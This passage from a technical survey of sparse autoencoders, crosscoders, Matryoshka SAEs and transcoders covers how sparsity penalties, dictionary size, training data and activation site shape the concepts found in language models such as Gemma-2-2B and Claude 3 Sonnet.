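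The measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c was almost flat over a wide range above 200. In layer 12, its minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The team recommends combining the measure with other tests where labels exist. The measure also relies on concepts having nearly perpendicular directions. Neighbouring weekdays don't have them, and if related concepts generally point in similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

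The correct L0 may also differ between concepts. In the first-letter experiments, the most accurate latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. These values are well below 200, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the first-letter test used different SAEs and only one latent per letter. Even within that test, rare letters such as z scored best at the lowest L0, while others scored best at higher L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise suspect that an L0 of 750 in Gemma-2-2B was too high for some latents and too low for others.

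A correct L0 is also no guarantee of success, as Korznikov and colleagues found with BatchTopK on artificial data.

### Concepts that seem to belong to one model

Sparsity penalties can also distort comparisons between networks. Developers turn a base model, which merely continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. To find out what fine-tuning changes, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It decomposes the activations of both models jointly. Each latent has a single strength for a given text but a separate direction for each model:

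Base model: x̂(base) = b(base) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(base)

Chat model: x̂(chat) = b(chat) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(chat)

Penalty: λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

If a latent's direction for the base model has almost zero length, the latent contributes only to the chat model. Researchers had suspected that these "chat-only" latents represented concepts that fine-tuning introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models have.

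The sparsity penalty can make a concept shared by the base and chat models appear exclusive to one of them, by shrinking a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's. For each model, training minimises (true contribution − c)² + λc, where c is the learned contribution and λ is the strength of the penalty. The best c is λ/2 below the true value, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.3, the chat model's contribution becomes 0.85 and the base model's becomes 0, so the concept appears to be exclusive to the chat model.

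The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. If a concept contributes 1 to both models, the penalty is 2λ whether the concept is represented by one shared latent or by two latents, one for each model, with a penalty of λ each. With two latents, a shared concept looks like one concept that fine-tuning removed and another that it added. The team found such pairs, with identical directions in the two models.

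To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They looked for the factor β that minimises

Σ ‖β fᵢ(x) dᵢ(chat) − x(base)‖²

over many texts, and divided it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have the concept. Applying the same test to the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, while applying it to the reconstruction reveals duplicates.

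The team trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. With the penalty on total strength, the crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The team then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100. It has no penalty that shortens directions, and because it limits the number of active latents, a duplicate takes up two places instead of one. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most passed. These included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several grounds for refusing a request.

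An intervention supported this result. The team added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the sum through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. They ranked the latents by how specific to the chat model they looked, judging by the lengths of their directions, and compared the top half with the bottom half. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of the response and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. For the other crosscoder, the lengths did not identify the latents that mattered, but the β test did.

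When the team added all latents, both crosscoders closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of the response and 59 per cent over the whole response. The penalty therefore changed how the dictionary divided the information, but not how much information it contained. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference between the models as the part they reconstructed. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a new concept from an old one that fine-tuning has made active in new situations.

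### Treating every token as unrelated to the last

SAE training adds up the penalty token by token. If one latent stays active with strength 1 for ten tokens of a story about Harry Potter, the penalty is 10λ. If ten unrelated latents are active for one token each, it is also 10λ. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probabilities. Minimising the loss is equivalent to looking for the most probable codes under the prior distribution

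P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T))

where z_t is the list of latent strengths at token t and R is the penalty. Because the prior is a product with one factor for each token, it treats the tokens as independent. Because all the factors have the same form, it also assumes that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at the beginning of a text as at the end.

The team compared these assumptions with the activations of two language models. They estimated the number of independent ways the activations vary at each position in a text. This number rose as the text went on, but hardly changed in a comparison signal with the same statistics at every position. The preceding 500 tokens also explained up to 80 per cent of the variance of an activation. The activations therefore seem to represent more concepts as a text goes on, and to carry over most of their content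 from earlier tokens.

This mismatch doesn't by itself prove that SAEs give wrong results. A latent can stay active through a whole passage even under a prior that treats tokens as independent, and the reconstruction error favours this if the activations require it. Lubana and colleagues also argue from the limit on active latents. If activations lie on a smooth surface with at least as many dimensions as there are active latents, an SAE with low error has to switch between different sets of latents even for neighbouring points. As the number of dimensions grows over the course of a text, a fixed L0 becomes more likely to break up the surface.

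Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D z_t(predictable) + D z_t(new)

Both parts use the same dictionary D. The method computes the predictable code from the earlier tokens using attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens. It then subtracts the predictable part and applies an ordinary sparse encoder to the remainder. The penalty applies only to the new part, so slowly changing concepts no longer have to fit within a small number of active latents.

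On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. On web text, its normalised error was 0.139, the same as for BatchTopK. The codes differed more clearly. The team divided the activations into slow and fast components and measured how similar each code was to them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
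| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In 50 artificial stories, predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while SAE codes showed little such difference. The team also used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Grouping the words by their SAE codes matched the misleading reading, while grouping them by their predictable codes matched the correct one.

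The predictable code changes more smoothly partly because it has access to all earlier tokens, while an SAE receives one activation at a time. Their equal reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one prior to the other. Since the predictable code has no sparsity penalty, we also have less reason to expect each of its latents to stand for a single concept. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method still makes an assumption about time, namely that the new parts of different tokens are independent, and that this assumption could be wrong.

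### The case for sparsity

The usual defence of sparsity is that any one input involves only a few of the concepts a network represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the token "Canada" involves concepts such as "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C", while thousands of others are irrelevant. Superposition provides a second argument, because a network can read overlapping concepts reliably only if few are present at once. On this view, the network could not work without sparsity, so a method that assumes sparsity uses a real property of the network.

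Theory and artificial data also support this. Dorrell found a condition under which dictionary learning keeps concepts separate, and sparse concepts that occur independently meet it. On artificial data, SAEs recovered independent concepts without error, and even recovered correlated ones when the L0 was correct.

These arguments make it plausible that few concepts are active at once, but SAE training also assumes that, of two codes with the same reconstruction error, the sparser one is closer to what the network represents. For the word "short", the penalty favours one active latent over two. Both are very few in a dictionary of 16,000, so the observation that few concepts matter doesn't support one code over the other.

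The experiment with the "short" latent suggests that the network does not itself store "short" and its first letter as a single merged direction. The latent affected spelling through its component along the probe for S, and the model uses that same direction for other words that start with S.

The first argument also doesn't specify how many concepts count as "few". The estimate of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B is higher than the L0 of many public SAEs, and if the number grows as a text gets longer, any fixed L0 will be wrong for some tokens. So even if sparsity in general is a reasonable assumption, the exact amount is a claim about the network that researchers have to test.

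None of the critics abandons sparsity. Minder and colleagues replace a penalty on total strength with a limit on the number of active latents, and Lubana and colleagues keep the penalty for the new part of each activation. Some such preference is necessary, as the example of the round cloud showed. The defence of sparsity is strongest for concepts that occur independently, but many concepts in language do not, since every dog is an animal and every insult is a statement about someone. Chanin and colleagues see this as a particular problem for monitoring a model for bias or deception with a single latent, because that latent may be inactive on forms of the behaviour that have their own latents.

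## Dictionary size, training data and which concepts receive a latent

A form of deception can have its own latent only if the dictionary is large enough and the training text contains enough examples of it. These conditions depend on each other because the number of latents is limited, and training uses them for the patterns that lower the loss most, which tend to be common in the data.

To see why, suppose that a network's concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and that concept i is present on a share pᵢ of the tokens, always with strength aᵢ. If no latent represents it, it adds pᵢaᵢ² to the average squared error (leaving aside the constant vector b). If a latent does represent it, the penalty reduces the latent's strength to aᵢ − λ/2, as in the crosscoder example. Compared with having no latent, the loss is lower by

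Gain from a latent for concept i: pᵢ (aᵢ − λ/2)²

as long as aᵢ is greater than λ/2. An SAE with N latents therefore reaches the lowest loss by representing the N concepts with the largest gains. When λ is small, a concept that is 100 times rarer than another must be 10 times as strong to yield the same gain. The concept's effect on the network's output doesn't appear in the formula. A common punctuation mark can therefore get a latent while a rare concept that determines whether a chatbot refuses a request does not.

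### How often a concept has to occur

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model prompts that ended with a name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description was specifically about the named concept. The team did this for 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

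Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. For each dictionary, the team found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was always slightly lower than 1 divided by the number of "alive" latents, those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents | Threshold slightly below |
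|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2 per cent | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35 per cent | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65 per cent | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so ten times as many latents would take about 100 times as much computation.

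Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and are about equally strong, a dictionary with N latents covers the N most common concepts, and the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can identify it together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

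The measurements also don't establish why some concepts lack latents. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude's own training text, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The SAE may have had too few examples of such a concept (a small pᵢ), or the model may have represented it only weakly (a small aᵢ). Distinguishing the two explanations requires training SAEs on different text while keeping the model fixed.

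### Splitting old latents and adding new ones

The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting, and the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found are an earlier example. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for new subjects, such as a group for earthquakes near the San Francisco latents, which the smallest dictionary lacked.

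The largest dictionary therefore had eleven latents for San Francisco but none for about two fifths of London's boroughs. Training starts to subdivide common concepts before every concept has a latent, because it adds latents wherever they lower the loss most. Describing a common concept in more detail can lower the loss more than describing a rare one for the first time.

Dictionary size would be less of a problem if one size were correct. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a network's true concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning it has no equally good alternative, leaves nothing out, and contains no unit that can be divided further. They used one method to test whether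 small dictionaries are complete and another to test whether the latents of large ones are atomic.

### Inserting latents from a larger SAE

The team trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. For the first test, which they call SAE stitching, they took a latent from a larger SAE and added its contribution to the reconstruction of a smaller one. If r = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct, and the added latent has strength f and a direction d of length one, the new squared error is

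‖r − f d‖² = ‖r‖² − 2f (r · d) + f²

The new error is lower than the old error if r · d is greater than f/2, so adding the latent helps if more than half of its contribution was missing from the smaller SAE's reconstruction. The team calls a latent "novel" if adding it lowers the average error. If the smaller SAE already represents the same information, adding the latent counts that information twice and the error rises.

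Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the team used cosine similarity to predict which latents would help when added to the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, a latent usually lowered the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. A simple case gives almost the same threshold. Suppose the activation is f d, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as well as it can with one latent whose direction has a similarity of s with d. Adding a latent that outputs f d changes the squared error from f²(1 − s²) to f²s², so the addition helps if s is below 0.71. The relation is less clear in other models. For two public Gemma-2-2B SAEs, the threshold that worked was 0.4.

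Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below the threshold when compared with those in the SAE half its size. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of these latents activated on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text that activated this latent, while the larger SAE's error rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

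Separate training runs can produce different latents even with the same dictionary size, but this explains few of the 657. When the team compared SAEs of equal size, 94 per cent of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold.

Latents in the larger SAE that are above the threshold carry mostly the same information as latents in the smaller SAE. The team grouped them with their counterparts and, in each group, replaced the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but their effect on the error varied. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the remaining groups, the team could turn one SAE into the next larger one in small steps.

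Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It doesn't rule out a correct size larger than any tested, but the reconstruction error provides no evidence of one. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error, by 18 per cent at first and by only 6 per cent between the two largest SAEs. One would expect the error to stop falling once a dictionary contained every concept, but it was still falling at the largest size tested.

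### Decomposing latents with a second SAE

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as though combining them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent every coloured shape with two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and needs only one at a time. As with the word "short", the penalty is lower for one latent than for two, so training favours the nine combinations even if colour and shape are independent and the network represents them separately.

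This kind of merging requires a large dictionary but, unlike absorption, doesn't require one concept to imply another. Three properties with ten values each need 30 latents if every value gets its own, and 1,000 if every combination does. Small dictionaries don't have room for the combinations, so the penalty on L0 or total strength does more harm through merging as the dictionary grows.

To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. Each direction dⱼ takes the place of an activation, and the meta-SAE has to rebuild it from a few directions of its own, called meta-latents:

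dⱼ ≈ b + Σᵢ gᵢ(dⱼ) mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the direction of meta-latent i, and gᵢ(dⱼ) is its strength on dⱼ. The team applied this to the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein had meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check such descriptions on a larger scale, the team gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, whereas random guessing would be correct for 20 per cent.

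The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE performed almost as well. This supports the view that many latents in a large dictionary combine concepts that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

The experiment shows that the latents can be divided, but not that the network divides them in the same way. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a component specific to Einstein. With 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE had to describe most latents using parts shared by many of them. A larger meta-SAE might have given Einstein a meta-latent of its own. The network could also have a single concept for Einstein whose direction is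 close to those of science and fame because the network uses all three in similar contexts.

Together, the two tests make it unlikely that any one dictionary size is correct. Small dictionaries leave out information. Larger ones add it but also merge things that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, though they studied only two language models and no SAE as large as those for Claude. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. When they used single latents to detect labelled concepts in eight data sets, no size was consistently best.

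### Too few latents for correlated concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when concepts are correlated, a small dictionary misrepresents even the concepts it includes. If a concept has no latent of its own, part of it ends up in the latents of concepts that tend to occur with it. They call this hedging.

Suppose the concept "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1). On 30 per cent of the inputs, "animal" is present alone, so the activation is (1, 0). On another 10 per cent, both are present, and the activation is (1, 1). The SAE has only one latent, whose direction makes an angle t with that of "animal". If the latent reconstructs each activation as well as it can, the average squared error is

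0.3 sin²t + 0.1 (1 − sin 2t)

A latent for "animal" alone (t = 0) has an error of 0.10, but the error is lowest, at 0.07, when t is about 17 degrees. The best latent therefore contains some "dog", even on inputs about cats. If "dog" is present on 30 per cent of inputs and "animal" appears alone on 10 per cent, the best angle is about 40 degrees, and the latent is almost an equal mixture of the two.

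Reconstruction error alone favours the mixture, so the penalty isn't the cause. Raising the penalty doesn't remove the mixture, since a latent that contains some "dog" is active on the same inputs as before. Errors from a low L0 have a similar cause, except that they arise when the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents in total.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on several versions of this problem. When the two concepts were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly, and the constant vector b picked up the other concept's direction with a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs that contained that concept. When the concepts were positively correlated but could occur separately, a strong sparsity penalty prevented hedging, because a mixed latent would have been active more often. When they were negatively correlated, the latent picked up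 a negative component of the other concept, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. SAEs with two latents learned the correct directions in both correlated cases.

To look for hedging in real networks, the team enlarged the dictionary. If an existing latent contains part of a concept that has no latent, it should lose that part once the concept gets one. Their test has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens, then make a copy with 64 additional latents.
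2. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens, and compare the directions of the original latents between them.
3. Measure how much of the difference lies in the space that the 64 new directions span, and subtract the same measure for 64 random directions.

A positive result means that the new latents took something over from the old ones. The team applied this test to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For layer 12 of Gemma, they varied the dictionary size from 128 to 65,536. Every SAE showed some hedging, but it was much more severe with 4,096 latents or fewer. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than those with a penalty on total strength, perhaps because this penalty prevents some hedging between positively correlated concepts.

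They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to HTML code that loads CSS stylesheets, the files that define how a web page looks. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mostly in such code but has other uses. Before the addition, this latent had apparently represented "rel" mixed with its most common use, loading stylesheets.

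The test measures only what 64 more latents can reveal, and concepts that still have no latent may remain mixed into the latents for other concepts. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in language models, because even very large dictionaries miss concepts and almost every concept is correlated with some others. They suspect that hedging helps explain why SAEs often do worse than probes, but they didn't test this directly. Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, and enlarging it does the opposite.

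### Training several sizes at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are an attempt to avoid choosing a single size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries of increasing size inside one SAE. The first might consist of latents 1 to 128, the second of latents 1 to 512, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and the loss adds up their results:

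Loss: average over x of Σₘ [ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ ]

Here m runs over the chosen sizes, x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and Sₘ is the penalty on their strengths. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each training batch. Since the first latents contribute to every term in the sum, training tends to use them for common, general concepts and later ones for details.

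In the example of animals and dogs, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" latent, and the "dog" latent appears only in larger dictionaries. On the activation (1, 1), the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, as in absorption, and 1 if it is active. The additional term therefore discourages solutions in which the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs.

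But the smallest dictionary is also a very small SAE, and a single latent for animals and dogs has the lowest error at an angle of 17 degrees. The term that discourages absorption therefore also encourages hedging. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts, three of which could occur only when the fourth, more general one was present. The first latent of a Matryoshka SAE contained positive components of the three specific concepts, while in an ordinary SAE the encoder of that latent contained negative components of them.

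Since the two errors have opposite signs, the team tried to make them cancel out by giving each size its own weight βₘ:

Loss: average over x of Σₘ βₘ [ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ ]

Setting all the weights to 1 gives the usual Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the full dictionary's weight to 0 gives an ordinary SAE. On the four artificial concepts, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents.

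They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten random seeds for each setting. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller one's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the SAEs had low absorption and did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at detecting labelled concepts with a few latents, removing one concept without affecting others, and avoiding splitting. But higher multiples did better on a test of removing misleading cues. They couldn't explain this difference, since the two removal tests should measure much the same ability. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance the two errors for every concept.

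*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the standard version also tends to come first or close to first in tests of detecting labelled concepts, removing chosen concepts and removing misleading correlations. Its performance stays stable or improves as the dictionary grows, so the choice of maximum size matters less. However, nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents will appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

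This design therefore requires choosing several sizes instead of one, as well as weights. It also assumes that concepts can be ordered from general to specific. "Animal" is more general than "dog", but it is less clear which of two independent concepts, such as a text's language and its topic, belongs in the smaller dictionary. If one is more common, training will tend to put it there.

### Web text and chat

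The training text can also determine whether a concept gets a latent. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied how Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small public chatbot, refuses harmful requests. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer, one using web text and other documents from the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million tokens of training data. The team put both kinds of text into the chat format that the model expects, so a difference in format couldn't explain the results.

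Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, with fewer active latents and more explained variance.

| Training text | Tested on chat: L0 | Tested on chat: explained variance | Tested on Pile: L0 | Tested on Pile: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 57 | 81.2 per cent | 71 | 74.2 per cent |
| Pile | 75 | 75.4 per cent | 63 | 80.8 per cent |

These averages don't show which concepts are missing, so the team needed a concept that they already knew the model used. Arditi and colleagues had previously identified a direction associated with refusal. One finds it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average activation on harmful ones at the last token. Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions. When both averages come from an SAE's reconstructions, the constant vector cancels out, and the reconstructed direction is

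r̂ = Σᵢ μᵢ dᵢ

where μᵢ is the average strength of latent i on the harmful instructions minus its average strength on the harmless ones.

The team ranked the latents by the size of μᵢ, took the first k, and chose new coefficients cᵢ to approximate the true direction r as closely as possible. They measured the remaining error as

‖r − Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ‖² / ‖r‖²

A single latent from the chat SAE reconstructed the true direction with lower error than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The chat SAE's full reconstruction was also closer to the true direction, although this SAE had fewer active latents on chat text.

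The first two latents from the chat SAE were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third was active at the end of harmless ones. The first latent from the Pile SAE was often active at the end of the chatbot's replies, and the second on line breaks in texts often about chemistry. The individual latent closest to refusal in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, including words such as "bomb". The team looked at these latents only briefly, but an intervention supported their reading, because the chat SAE's closest latent affected refusals more than the Pile SAE's.

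Frequency is a plausible explanation. The Pile contains many texts about violence but few requests for help with it. Suppose, for illustration, that such requests account for one token in 10 million in the Pile and one in 10,000 in the chat data. If the rule from Claude's SAEs applied here, a dictionary with 32,768 latents would probably include the concept when trained on chat and omit it when trained on the Pile. A much larger dictionary could then make up for unsuitable data, but Kissane and colleagues trained only one size, so they did not test this.

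Their design also helps with the question that remained open for Claude. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the model's own representation of refusal can't explain the difference between them. The team then trained two more SAEs on the base model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this task.

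The amount of data doesn't explain the result. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions from the chat data, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which had four times as many tokens. But the team used one small model, one type of SAE and one training run for each data set. Another random seed could have changed which latents appeared, though probably not enough to explain the difference between one latent and more than 32. The team also cites similar claims about chat data for a larger Llama model and about adding biology texts to the training data of other SAEs.

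Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and use it for any question, but they now consider this much less likely. When a general SAE fails, they recommend training one on data from the relevant field, which means choosing the text with a particular concept in mind. That data may also be too narrow. One commenter on the post guessed that an SAE trained only on refusals would have more latents than concepts to represent, and would use the extra latents for unhelpful combinations. This would be the same kind of merging that Leask and colleagues found in large dictionaries, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

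### Chat data for a larger model

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether chat data would improve the SAEs in their Gemma Scope collection. They had trained the collection's SAEs for chat models on those models' activations, but used ordinary training text in chat format, not real conversations. The team suspected that this had made the SAEs worse at detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained new SAEs entirely on chat data, fine-tuned existing ones on it, and compared the results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

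The SAEs were tested on requests from sources and in forms that were absent from the probes' training data. A linear probe on the raw activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. The best single latent from a general SAE did much worse, and training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Combinations of five or more latents came close to the linear probe, but a small gap generally remained on the new requests.

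How the chat data entered the training made little difference. New SAEs did about as well as fine-tuned ones, and replacing some of the old latents with random ones before fine-tuning had no clear effect on detection. Even adding the probes' training requests to the fine-tuning data brought no significant improvement. The team warns that noise could have hidden small differences.

Adding these requests should have helped more if a shortage of relevant text were the only problem. Part of the gap comes from information missing from the reconstructions. A linear probe trained on the general SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new requests than one trained on the raw activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With a fine-tuned SAE, the difference was 0.039. Smith and colleagues also consider it possible that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and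 that the probe combines many other concepts. In that case, there would be no reason to expect even an SAE with the right data and enough latents to learn a separate latent for harmful intent.

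## The activation site and the choice between representations and computations

Dictionary size and training text influence which of the concepts present at a given place in the network get a latent. The choice of place, called the activation site, determines which concepts are present and whether the latents describe what the network represents or what it computes.

### Three views of one layer

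Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. If x is the residual stream just before an MLP, the MLP computes y = MLP(x), and the residual stream afterwards is x + y. Researchers can train an SAE on x, on y or on x + y, or they can train a transcoder to predict y from x.

To illustrate the difference, suppose three numbers stand for "Paris", "Rome" and "capital city", and the MLP adds "capital city" whenever either city is present.

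| Token | Before the MLP, x | MLP output, y | After the MLP, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Rome | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

An SAE trained on y can learn "capital city" but not "Paris", because y is the same for both cities. An SAE trained on x can learn the two cities, but "capital city" has no direction of its own in x. All three concepts are present in x + y, but in this tiny data set the sparsity penalty favours merging "capital city" into the latents for the two cities, as in absorption. An SAE trained on x + y also can't show whether this MLP or an earlier layer added a concept.

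A transcoder could have one latent that reads the first two numbers and writes the third, and this latent would record both the effect and its cause. It could instead have one latent for Paris and another for Rome, each writing "capital city". Both versions predict y exactly, with one latent active at strength 1, so the loss doesn't determine whether the MLP has one general rule or two specific ones.

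Attention creates a larger difference between sites because it brings in information from other tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Before the first attention layer, the activation at a token depends only on the token and its position, so an SAE trained on those activations could not learn this distinction, however large its dictionary.

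### Tracing a computation through an MLP

To explain how one concept leads to another, researchers have to connect latents before an MLP with latents after it. This is difficult with SAEs because the MLP's neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two concepts. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 1, but has no effect if x₂ is 0. An SAE latent typically acts through very many such neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) argues that the resulting circuits are either unmanageably large or fail to separate what holds for one input from what holds in general.

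They used transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder latent writes along a fixed direction dᵢ, and a latent in a later layer reads the residual stream with fixed weights wⱼ. Leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply between layers, the direct contribution of latent i to the score of latent j is

fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · wⱼ)

A latent's contribution to a later latent is its strength, which depends on the input, multiplied by the connection between them, which is the same for every input. If a latent for "capital city" writes (0, 0, 1) and a later latent reads with the weights (0, 0, 2), the connection is 2. The contribution is then 2 when the first latent has strength 1, and 1 when it has strength 0.5.

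Only the connections between transcoder latents are constant across inputs. The strength of a latent varies with the input, as it does in an SAE. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, nevertheless calls the latents themselves input-invariant. Many of the connections may also be meaningless. In superposition, the directions of unrelated concepts overlap slightly, so dᵢ · wⱼ is seldom exactly zero. Anthropic's July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread lists this interference among the problems that remain after dictionary learning.

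Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, human interpretability and faithfulness to the original model. The team also used them to study a known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

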